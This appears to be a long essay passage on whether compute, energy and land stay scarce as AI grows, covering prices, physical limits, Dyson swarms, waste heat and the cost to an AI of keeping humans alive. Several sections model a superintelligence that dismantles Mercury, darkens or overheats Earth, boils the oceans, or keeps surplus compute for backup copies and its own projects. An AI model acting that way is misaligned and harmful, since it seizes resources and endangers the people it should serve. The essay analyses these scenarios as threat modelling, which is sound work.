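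If spending on AI falls instead, people spend the money on other things, which can make those things scarcer. Suppose a household has $100 and spends $20 on AI and a quarter of the remaining $80 on land rent. If its AI bill drops to $4, it has $96 left, and its spending on rent rises from $20 to $24. The amount of land hasn't changed, so if every household does this, land rents rise by a fifth. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* derives a general version of this result, in which the rent on a good that machines can't multiply rises if and only if total spending on the automated good falls. So even if compute stopped being scarce, people might compete harder for land.

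### A fixed stock and a limit on throughput

Compute can also become cheap without anyone making more chips. Suppose a data centre has 100 chips that each do 5 jobs a day. If the price just covered the electricity, customers would want 1,000 jobs a day, but the chips can do only 500. The owners can raise the price until customers want only 500. Economists call the amount charged above running costs rent.

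Now suppose better software lets each of the 100 chips do 20 jobs a day. The data centre can then do 2,000 jobs, but customers still want only 1,000, so half the chips stand idle. If the chips have several owners, the owners will undercut each other until the price covers only the electricity, and the rent disappears even though the number of chips hasn't changed.

In general, *K* chips that each do *a* jobs earn a rent only if

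*aK* < *D*(*c*)

where *c* is the running cost of a job and *D*(*c*) is the number of jobs that customers want at that price. Better software raises *a*, which tends to remove the rent. But it may also make AI useful for more things, which raises *D* and can bring the rent back.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* simulates both cases. With a fixed stock of compute and fixed demand, rising productivity cut the rent on the stock from 64 to almost zero. With a hard limit on throughput (the work the chips can do per day) and demand that kept reaching that limit, the rent rose from 446 to 607. These numbers are in arbitrary units and are not forecasts. A superintelligence could keep getting more work out of a fixed number of chips until it reached the limits of physics. After that, its supply of energy and matter would limit throughput, and the rent would last as long as there was unmet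 demand.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

AI has become cheaper very quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected past and current prices for running language models on standard tests, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI puts the yearly factor between 9 and 900, depending on the level of performance.

Spending on compute has risen even as prices have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, roughly a 90-fold rise in the yearly rate. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 in a year while spending quadruples, a company could buy 20 to 40 times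 as much AI output of that quality as the year before. The companies didn't buy that much, because they spent much of the money on training and larger models.

Buyers have done something similar. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on tests came from models that were more expensive to run. In 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent and of the middle one by 20 percent, but left the price of the best one unchanged, according to Contrary Research's *The Frontier AI Price Wars Continue*. Customers who always wanted the best model therefore saved nothing.

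The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this pattern may persist. He argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so someone has to pay for the improvement every time a model runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast and that Ord's argument rests on limited data. Both could be right, since last year's abilities can become cheap while the newest ones stay expensive. Scarcity would then last as long as buyers kept switching to the newest abilities.

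The supply of compute is also growing quickly. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but can't yet distinguish them from chance. The chips have also become better suited to running AI agents, which must keep a lot of text in memory. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for this work rose 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

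Demand may be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* reports that the number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. It estimates that capacity, for a model of fixed size, has grown 3.4-fold a year. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9-fold a year, and even a hundredfold surplus would be gone in a little over four years.

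It is harder to say whether the shortage has already arrived. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, depending mostly on how much text each request contained. It estimated potential demand from software engineers at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Those ranges overlap too much to show whether demand exceeds supply, and token counts don't distinguish small models from large ones. But Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, which it would have no reason to do if it had idle chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, even with record investment.

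### Researchers whose employer pays

Most customers limit their use of AI because they pay for it. Researchers at AI companies have much less reason to limit theirs, and their use has grown fastest. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, citing OpenAI, reports that its median researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March 2026. Fortune (2026) put the figure at more than $600 by mid-August, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) put it at $2,400 in October.

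That is a 170-fold rise in about seven months, or slightly more than one doubling a month. OpenAI values the usage at the prices it charges customers, which probably exceed its own costs. In October, the average researcher's agents worked a combined 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents.

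These researchers are probably the best available evidence of what happens when skilled people can use nearly as much AI as they like, and so far they keep finding more to do with it. But after twelve more monthly doublings, the median would reach almost $10 million a day per researcher. OpenAI couldn't pay that, so the growth has to slow soon, whether or not the researchers have run out of ideas.

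When compute is short, a company has to choose between its own research and its customers. Few companies publish enough to show how they divide it. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending covers only Anthropic and two Chinese firms, Minimax and Z.ai. Epoch's estimate of the compute available to Google DeepMind ranges from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, partly because Google doesn't reveal how it divides its compute among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

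The leading developers can still grow faster than the total supply of compute by taking a larger share of it, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to other uses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, while the capacity of newly sold chips was growing 2.5-fold a year. Once the leading developers have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless they use their chips more efficiently.

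### Electricity bills

A single chatbot query takes less electricity than running a microwave for ten seconds, but AI computing as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Data centres and households often buy from the same grid, so AI and people are already competing for energy.

New data centres can raise or lower household electricity bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centres then buy another 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and power lines can supply this, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 4 cents. If the grid needs new ones that cost another $500 million a year, and all customers share the expense, it rises to 6 cents.

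Events on PJM, a grid that serves 13 states in the eastern United States, look more like the second case. Power plants there receive a payment for promising to be available. In most of the region, that payment rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to about $270 in the year that began in June 2025, and the grid's market monitor attributed most of the rise to existing and expected data centres. Households pay part of this cost through their bills. A government could make data centres pay for the plants and lines they need, so the harm to households comes partly from how regulators divide the costs.

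### Human demand and AI demand

The figures for 2025 and 2026 show strong rebound, with an elasticity that appears to be well above 1. But they come from an economy where people decide what to buy and AI systems mostly do what people ask, so they don't show what a superintelligence would want.

The growth may not last even among people. Use of a new product often grows fast while it is spreading and then levels off. Investors are also paying for much of the expansion. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investments that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed the cash their businesses bring in before the end of 2026. If investors lost patience, spending on compute could fall even though people still wanted more of it.

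### How long energy use could keep growing

World energy use is about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off 19 trillion times as much. Growing from one to the other takes 44 doublings, because 2⁴⁴ is about 18 trillion. At a yearly growth rate *g*, the number of years is

ln(1.9 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + *g*)

which is 117 years at 30 percent.

| Growth in energy use | Time to match all the sunlight reaching Earth | Time to match the Sun's whole output |
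|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 307 years | 1,035 years |
| 30% a year | 35 years | 117 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every three months | 3 years | 11 years |

The last row is close to Carl Shulman's guess that a machine economy might double every few months. Waste heat would stop growth on the Earth's surface well before the last doubling, so most of the later doublings would have to happen in space. Building a Dyson swarm might also take far longer than calculated, and any delay would make energy scarcer in the meantime.

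The table shows that the Sun's brightness matters less than it seems to. If the Sun were a thousand times as bright, an economy that doubled every year would need only ten more years to use all of its light. A huge supply of energy can end scarcity for good only if demand stops growing at some point.

### How much computing the Sun could power

An AI could keep adding computing power after its energy supply stopped growing by using less energy for each calculation. For ordinary computers, physics limits how far this can go. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

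A bit is either 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible starting states then lead to the same final state. But the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. At a temperature *T*, measured from absolute zero, the minimum heat is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

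where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the Sun's output by it gives

3.83 × 10²⁶ / 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷

bit erasures a second.

Today's chips are far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation erases about 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, it must use at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Chips could then become about 240,000 times as efficient, or about 18 doublings.

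AI now uses about 30 gigawatts. Growing from that to all the energy people use would take about 9 doublings, and reaching the Sun's output would take another 44. Adding the 18 doublings from efficiency gives a total of about 71. If AI's computing power kept doubling every nine months, it would reach this ceiling in 53 years.

Colder computers could perform more erasures with the same power, because the energy per erasure is proportional to the temperature. At 30 kelvin instead of 300, they could perform ten times as many. But a surface gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the colder computer would need 10,000 times as much area to give off the same heat. A shell that radiated the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin would be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At 30 kelvin it would have to be 172 times as far, nearly six times the distance to Neptune.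 Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps even empty space at 2.7 kelvin, so cooling can't multiply the total number of erasures by more than about 110, or just under 7 doublings.

### Computers that don't erase

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, three pairs of inputs could have produced that result, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, it might leave the first bit alone and flip the second whenever the first is 1. Using the gate again restores the original pair.

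A reversible computer fills up with intermediate results as it works, and erasing them would use the energy it was meant to save. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that the computer can avoid this by copying out its answer and then running the whole calculation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state. The minimum energy required then depends on the length of the answer, which may be tiny compared with the number of steps.

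Such machines would still lose some energy to friction and electrical resistance. They can reduce this by running slowly, since in many designs the energy lost in each step is proportional to the speed. A machine that takes *f* steps a second then uses power *bf*², where *b* depends on the design. If *N* machines share a total power *P*, each can run at a speed of √(*P* / *bN*), and together they do

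√(*PN* / *b*)

steps a second.

If an AI ran a hundred times as many reversible computers on the same power, each would run at a tenth of the speed, and together they would do ten times as much computing. So the AI could keep adding computing power without more energy if it had more matter to build with. More energy would still help, because four times the power would double the number of steps. Real machines also make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which takes energy. Reversible computing would therefore greatly raise the limit on computation and make matter scarcer, but the AI would still have a use for the energy it gave to people.

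Seth Lloyd's limits, which Jessica Taylor used in arguing that an AI would take the Sun apart, are higher still. In 2000 Lloyd calculated the greatest number of operations that a given amount of energy allows, however ingenious the design:

2*E* / πħ operations a second

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If *E* includes all the energy in the computer's mass, a one-kilogram computer could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a computer would have to be a fireball at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control one.

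A computer with the mass of the Sun would have a limit of about 10⁸¹ operations a second. Operations aren't the same as erasures, so the comparison is rough, but this is nearly 10³⁴ times the earlier ceiling. Growth that doubled every nine months would close that gap in 113 doublings, or 85 years. New physics might raise the limit again, but steady exponential growth would eventually reach the higher limit too.

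### Expansion into space

An AI that had used up the solar system could go on to other stars, but not at an exponential rate for long. Its machines can't travel faster than light, so after *t* years they are at most *t* light years away. The volume of space within their reach is

(4/3)π*t*³

cubic light years. If stars are spread evenly, the AI's resources grow no faster than that volume, at a yearly rate of 3/*t*. After 100 years this is 3 percent, and after 1,000 years it is 0.3 percent. Each doubling takes longer than the one before. An AI that had been expanding for 10,000 years would need another 2,600 to double what it had.

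Growth of 30 percent a year for a century would multiply the AI's energy use by 250 billion. But even at the speed of light, the AI could travel only 100 light years in that time. Only about 15,000 stars lie within that distance of the Sun, and most of them are much dimmer than it is. The whole galaxy gives off perhaps 30 billion times as much light as the Sun. An economy that already used all of the Sun's light and grew at 30 percent a year would need that much after another 92 years, but the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so most of it would still be out of reach.

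Even this slow growth would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away too fast for anything sent from here to reach them. If about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, as Vladimir Nesov estimates, expanding from one galaxy to all of them would take only 32 more doublings.

A population of AIs could grow faster than its supply of stars, because the speed of light limits expansion but not copying. If the population grew by 30 percent a year, it would outpace the supply of new stars after little more than a decade of expansion at the speed of light, and each AI's share would shrink from then on. Shortages could therefore return in an economy that once had far more than it needed, but only if the AIs wanted more copies of themselves or more computing power for each one.

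### Could demand run out?

All these limits are on supply, and a limited supply is scarce only if people want more than there is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists energy, land, minerals and computing infrastructure among the things that may stay limited once AI can do most mental work. Scarcity could still end in practice if demand for them levelled off before reaching those limits.

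Human demand for energy has already levelled off in some places. Americans use about a fifth less energy per person than they did at the peak in the 1970s, although their incomes have roughly doubled. This is partly because the United States now imports more of its manufactured goods, but more efficient machines also cut energy use, and people didn't respond by keeping their homes much warmer.

Suppose there were 10 billion people and each wanted a megawatt, more than 100 times what the average American uses today. Their total demand would equal 6 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the Sun gives off 38 billion times that demand. If nobody had any use for the rest, anyone could have a thousand times their share without depriving anyone else, and an AI would give up nothing by letting sunlight reach the Earth.

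Demand for computing might level off as well, partly because people can reuse the results. Once an AI has designed a drug or proved a theorem, anyone can copy the answer with almost no computing, so a civilisation has to solve each problem only once. The most valuable problems will probably get attention early, and later ones might be harder and less valuable to solve.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models how the price of compute depends on whether compute or problems are scarcer. In the model, each solved problem is worth 1, and an AI working alone solves a fraction *z* of the problems it tries. While there are more problems than the available compute can handle, a unit of compute rents for *z*. Once there is more compute than the problems require, some of it stands idle and the rent for compute falls to zero. The income then goes to whoever owns the problems.

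Entrepreneurs could respond by creating new problems for AI to solve. Garicano describes this as turning a vague need into a clear task, with the right data and a way to check the result. Suppose this costs *C* per task. If *C* is less than *z*, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and its rent settles at *z* − *C*. For example, if *z* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.5, the rent is 0.3. If *C* is 0.9, entrepreneurs create no new tasks, and the rent stays at zero.

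Garicano writes about an economy that serves people, but the same condition could apply to an AI working for itself. A superintelligence would probably be very good at finding tasks, which would make *C* small and keep compute scarce. However, an AI that had already dealt with everything it cared about might find no remaining task worth even a small effort.

Diminishing returns alone wouldn't make an AI stop expanding. Suppose each doubling of compute is worth the same to it, so that one more chip is worth a billionth as much when it has a billion times as many. If building another machine uses up only chips and energy, those are also worth a billionth as much to the AI, so any machine that soon produces more than went into it is still worth building. The AI would stop only if expansion had some drawback that didn't shrink in the same way, such as the risk of creating a rival, or if its wants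 had a limit.

Demand would also have to level off for everyone able to buy or take compute, since even one AI with open-ended goals could use whatever the others left. Lasting abundance is therefore most plausible if people or a single AI control most resources, have limited wants, and can prevent anyone else from multiplying without limit. These conditions are possible, but cheap production wouldn't create them.

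### Signs that demand was levelling off

Total spending would be more informative than falling prices, which are compatible with both rebound and saturation. If the price of AI output kept falling tenfold a year and people's use of it grew only threefold, spending would drop by 70 percent a year, and AI companies would start to release chips and power for other uses. Economists would have to count improvements in model quality as part of output, or they might mistake a switch to more expensive models for a loss of interest.

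Idle chips would be stronger evidence that demand for compute was saturated. Owners would rent out older chips for little more than the price of the electricity, then switch them off while they still worked. But overbuilding could also leave chips idle for a few years, as it did with fibre-optic cable after 2000, so idle chips would suggest saturation only if they persisted through large price cuts and several generations of better models.

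OpenAI's researchers are among the people with the fewest limits on their AI use. If their use stopped growing without a quota or budget holding it back, and while their employer was willing to pay for more, that would suggest that even experts can run out of useful things to ask for.

None of that would reveal much about what AIs want for themselves. Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents far more compute than a task required and letting them return what they didn't need. They could repeat the test with more capable models and longer tasks. If more capable agents returned a larger share, that would be some evidence for limited wants. If they kept using the surplus for things nobody had asked for, such as extra checks, backup copies or projects of their own, that would be a reason to expect that a superintelligence would never have energy to spare.

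## What it would cost to provide for people

If energy stays scarce, an AI could use whatever it gives to people for something else. How much it gives up depends on how much it provides and how far its industry has grown. The table estimates what each level of provision would require for 8 billion people.

| Provision | Power | Compared with world energy use | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output |
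|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: 100 W per body | 0.8 TW | 4% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| An AI assistant: 1 kW each | 8 TW | 40% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| A comfortable life: 10 kW each | 80 TW | 4 times | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A habitable Earth: its present sunlight | 174,000 TW | 8,700 times | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A growing share: 1% of everything | rises with the total | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Ten kilowatts is slightly more than the average American now uses for all purposes. One more kilowatt would run an H100 chip and its cooling, or 50 AI workers if computers became as efficient as brains. At 11 kilowatts per person, giving everyone a comfortable life and an AI assistant would take 88 terawatts, or 4.4 times the world's present energy use.

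As the total energy supply grows, giving people a fixed amount of energy takes a smaller share of it, but giving them a fixed percentage does not. One percent of the Sun's output is 22 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and an AI that wanted more energy would be as reluctant to give that up as it would be to give up 1 percent of today's supply.

### Food and land

The AI would give up the most to provide for people at the start, while it shares one planet with them. The 0.8 terawatts for survival includes only the energy in people's food, but growing that food also takes a lot of land. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre on the same land would produce 640 terawatts, 800 times the energy people get from eating.

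An AI that wanted the land could make people's food in factories. If 10 percent of the electricity ended up as energy in the food, this would take 8 terawatts. Solar panels to supply that would cover 200,000 square kilometres, an eightieth of today's cropland. So an AI could keep people alive without using much land, unless it also kept farms and countryside. Supplying the 88 terawatts needed for everyone to live comfortably would take about 2.2 million square kilometres of panels, or 1.5 percent of the Earth's land.

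So far, the conflict over land and power has mostly been about permission to build data centres and connect them to the grid. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that new data centres in many parts of the United States wait up to five years for a grid connection. It also cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth more than $98 billion by mid-2025. These obstacles protect people only while governments can enforce them.

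### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. If industry adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates away the extra amount.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming. If *f* is the waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and *T* is the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, the planet warms by

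*T* × ((1 + *f*)^¼ − 1)

The fourth root appears because the heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, which is 122,000 terawatts. For small amounts of waste heat, each addition equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight warms the Earth by about 0.7°C.

| Warming | Waste heat | Compared with world energy use | Time to reach it if energy use doubles yearly |
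|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1,700 TW | 85 times | 6 years |
| 6°C | 10,500 TW | 520 times | 9 years |
| 12°C | 21,600 TW | 1,080 times | 10 years |
| 42°C | 88,000 TW | 4,400 times | 12 years |

This warming would add to any warming from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of 6°C might make the world's ecosystems collapse, and that a rise of 12°C could make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals. With a rise of about 42°C, the planet might start to lose its water to space. They find that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years even if energy use grew by only 1 percent a year.

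Their formula leaves out clouds, winds and much else. As a check, they applied it to the heat that industry in the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. It gave 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The real limits may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table.

The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly catch light that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add heat only by reflecting less light than the Earth would have. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, perfectly efficient black panels would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity. At a more ordinary efficiency of 20 percent, they would add 1.5 units, compared with 3 for a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity.

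In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman calls waste heat the Earth's hardest limit to engineer around. He thinks the planet could sustain roughly a million watts per person, which comes to 8,000 terawatts in total. By the formula, producing that much power would warm the Earth by 4.6°C with fusion or 1.4°C with perfect solar panels.

Giving everyone a comfortable life would take about 88 terawatts, which would warm the planet by only about 0.05°C. To keep the Earth habitable, an AI would mainly give up the other industry it could have built there. If it limited total warming from waste heat to 1°C, it could use at most 1,700 terawatts of non-solar power on the planet. A comfortable life for everyone would take 5 percent of that, and survival 0.05 percent.

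An AI might choose to exceed the limit briefly. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the oceans as a coolant that an AI could heat and boil off. Warming all their water by 1°C takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, so if the heat spread evenly, the oceans could absorb 100,000 terawatts for nearly two years per degree of warming. This might be very useful to an AI that expected to move most of its industry off the planet within a few years, but the Earth might no longer be habitable by the time it left.

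### Moving industry into space

Heat that machines release far from the Earth doesn't warm it. Shulman expects this to push industry off the planet, since few computers need to be on Earth. Billions of AI researchers could run in orbit and send back drug designs.

Fortune (2026) reports that strained power grids have renewed companies' interest in orbital data centres, although experts doubt that space can replace sites on the ground any time soon. Forethought is more optimistic. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth, and Forethought estimates that cooling equipment would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost.

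The main expense of an orbital data centre is launching it. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would break even once launch prices fell from about $1,500 a kilogram to about $100. Nobody could replace failed chips, so an orbital data centre might lose 38 percent of its computing power over five years. Forethought thinks that, without transformative AI, space is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of compute before 2030 but could house most new capacity during the 2030s.

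A superintelligence could probably solve these problems faster. If it had to move its industry into space eventually, moving early for people's sake might delay it very little. The delay would be longer if launches became much cheaper once there was a huge industry on the ground, or if the AI could grow faster at first by burning the Earth's oil and gas.

### When the Earth would lose its sunlight

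Moving into space removes one danger to the Earth but eventually creates another. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation with fully automated industry could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. Their power launches material into space to make solar collectors, which beam power back to launch more material.

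"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that solar collectors turn a third of the sunlight hitting them into useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off Mercury, and that half of the planet's material is suitable for making collectors. It also assumes that processing the material and putting it into orbit takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years.

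Sunlight on Earth would barely dim for most of this time. Because processing takes five years, collectors made from material mined in the last four years would reach their orbits between about year 32 and year 36. The finished swarm would have enough mirrors to cover a whole sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so unless it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, the Earth would go from nearly full daylight to darkness in about four years. A superintelligence might work faster. If each cycle took six months instead of five years, the whole project might take about three years.

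thequantummilkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticizes the schedule for the heat it would produce. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow another nine times that for processing and losses. If all that extra energy became heat on the planet's surface over four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

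The AI could avoid much of this heat by processing the material in space or using less of it. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for mirrors as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, but they expect the mirrors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film alone would take about 0.2 percent of Mercury. So the heat problem casts doubt on the 31-year estimate for dismantling Mercury, but it doesn't show that Earth would keep its sunlight for much longer than that.

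### A gap that follows the Earth

If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors at Mercury's distance, it would have to leave a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide to let the Earth keep all its sunlight. The gap would need to be this wide because the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole face in a narrowing cone. The gap would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, about 30,000 times the share of the Sun's light that the Earth receives, which is one part in 2.2 billion. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, but the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out.

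The hole in the swarm would also have to move with the Earth. Objects closer to the Sun orbit faster, at about 48 kilometres a second at Mercury's distance compared with 30 at the Earth's. If the AI only left out some collectors, the hole would orbit with the rest. It would pass between the Earth and the Sun once every 116 days, giving the Earth about half a day of mostly partial sunlight each time.

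One way round this is to leave a ring of the sphere permanently open, so that the Earth has a clear view of the Sun all year. For full daylight, the ring has to be 860,000 kilometres wide, like the hole, and it takes up 0.7 percent of the sphere. That is about 170 times the estimate from treating the Sun as a point of light. In that estimate, the ring is only as wide as the Earth appears from the Sun, which is 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians, and it covers half that fraction of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A ring that narrow would let through less than 1 percent of the Earth's daylight, because only a thin strip of the Sun would be visible from the Earth.

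Ordinary orbits can't keep such a ring clear either, because they all cross the plane of the Earth's orbit, where the ring lies. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes a possible solution in which reflectors follow unusual, parallel orbits stacked one above another. Pressure from sunlight could hold them there, but reflectors near the poles of the swarm would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. The mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation weigh nearly 4 kilograms per square metre.

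A better option might be for each collector to turn edge-on whenever it passed between the Earth and the Sun. The average collector would need to do this for only about 7 minutes a year, so the swarm would lose very little energy. This would require precise control of every collector, but the AI would need that anyway, for as long as the swarm existed, to stop them from hitting each other. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates that a full swarm on random orbits at the Earth's distance would destroy itself within about a year if nobody steered it, as debris from each collision caused more collisions. *Dust to Dust* (2026) discusses arranging the orbits in orderly belts, but Lacki finds that this doesn't delay the first collisions if the orbits are still random enough for collectors to meet.

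### Keeping the Earth cool

The swarm would also give off heat. If its collectors turned a third of the sunlight into useful power and radiated the rest evenly outwards, the Earth would receive two thirds as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Without a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through, the Earth would be dark, with a temperature of roughly −20°C if it absorbed all the infrared. With a gap, it would receive the infrared on top of normal daylight and, by Balbi and Lingam's formula, would warm by about 50°C if it absorbed all of it. If Anyone Builds It makes this point in a footnote and says the AI would have to aim the heat carefully to avoid overheating the Earth.

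Building the swarm outside the Earth's orbit would leave the daylight alone. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concludes that only a swarm beyond the Earth's orbit could let life continue here while keeping solar cells at a suitable temperature. But its panels would still send some heat inwards. A complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C, according to Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?*

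Peters suggests a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would warm the Earth by less than 3°C. It would cover 22 percent of a sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine, and turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would produce about eight times as much electricity, partly because they assume more efficient collectors. An AI that chose Peters's design to protect the Earth could therefore give up most of the power it might otherwise have had.

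An AI could approach the minimum of one part in 2.2 billion only with a carefully controlled swarm. It might do slightly better by replacing daylight altogether. Plants use less than half of the energy in sunlight, so the AI could send the Earth only the colours they need and warm the planet with some of its own waste heat, though people would then depend on it for daylight.

### How much the AI would be delayed

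An AI that expected to collect far more energy later might care less about the energy it gave people now than about how much the gift slowed its growth. For example, its energy supply might double every year if it reinvested everything, and grow more slowly in proportion to how much it gave away.

A one-off gift of 1 percent of its capital leaves it with 99 percent. It catches up with where it would have been after

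log₂(1 / 0.99) = 0.0145 years

or about 5 days. After that it stays 5 days behind schedule, however long it goes on growing. A standing gift of 1 percent of output slows growth for as long as it lasts. The 44 doublings from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output would take 44 / 0.99 years instead of 44, a delay of about 5 months.

A fixed supply of energy, such as 0.8 terawatts forever, has the same effect as a one-off gift, because it soon becomes a negligible part of the total. If the AI controls *K* terawatts when it starts to supply *h* terawatts, the eventual delay in years is

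log₂(*K* / (*K* − *h*))

| Energy the AI controls when it starts | Delay from survival (0.8 TW) | Delay from a comfortable life with AI services (88 TW) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 3 weeks | more than the AI has |
| 200 TW | 2 days | 10 months |
| 1,700 TW | 6 hours | 4 weeks |
| 20,000 TW | 30 minutes | 2 days |

If the economy doubled every three months, all these delays would be a quarter as long. An AI could also reduce the delay by providing for survival first and comfort later. If it waited to provide comfort until power grew from 200 terawatts to 1,700, which would take about three years at yearly doubling, providing comfort would cause a delay of 4 weeks instead of 10 months.

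These delays don't include anything the AI would give up by limiting heat on the Earth. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive through an AI's industrial expansion would probably slow that expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this slowdown would matter more to the AI than the energy people would use.

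The loss from the delay can be measured in galaxies that move out of reach as the universe expands. Something leaving now at the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that number falls by about three each year. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 4 billion, partly because they include only bright galaxies. A year's delay shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion, so a month's delay shrinks it by about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy.

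Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, and that keeping people alive only as uploads (minds running on computers) might take about a trillionth. A billionth equals about five years of delay, and a trillionth less than two days. His estimate for the Earth therefore holds even if protecting it takes much longer than he expects.

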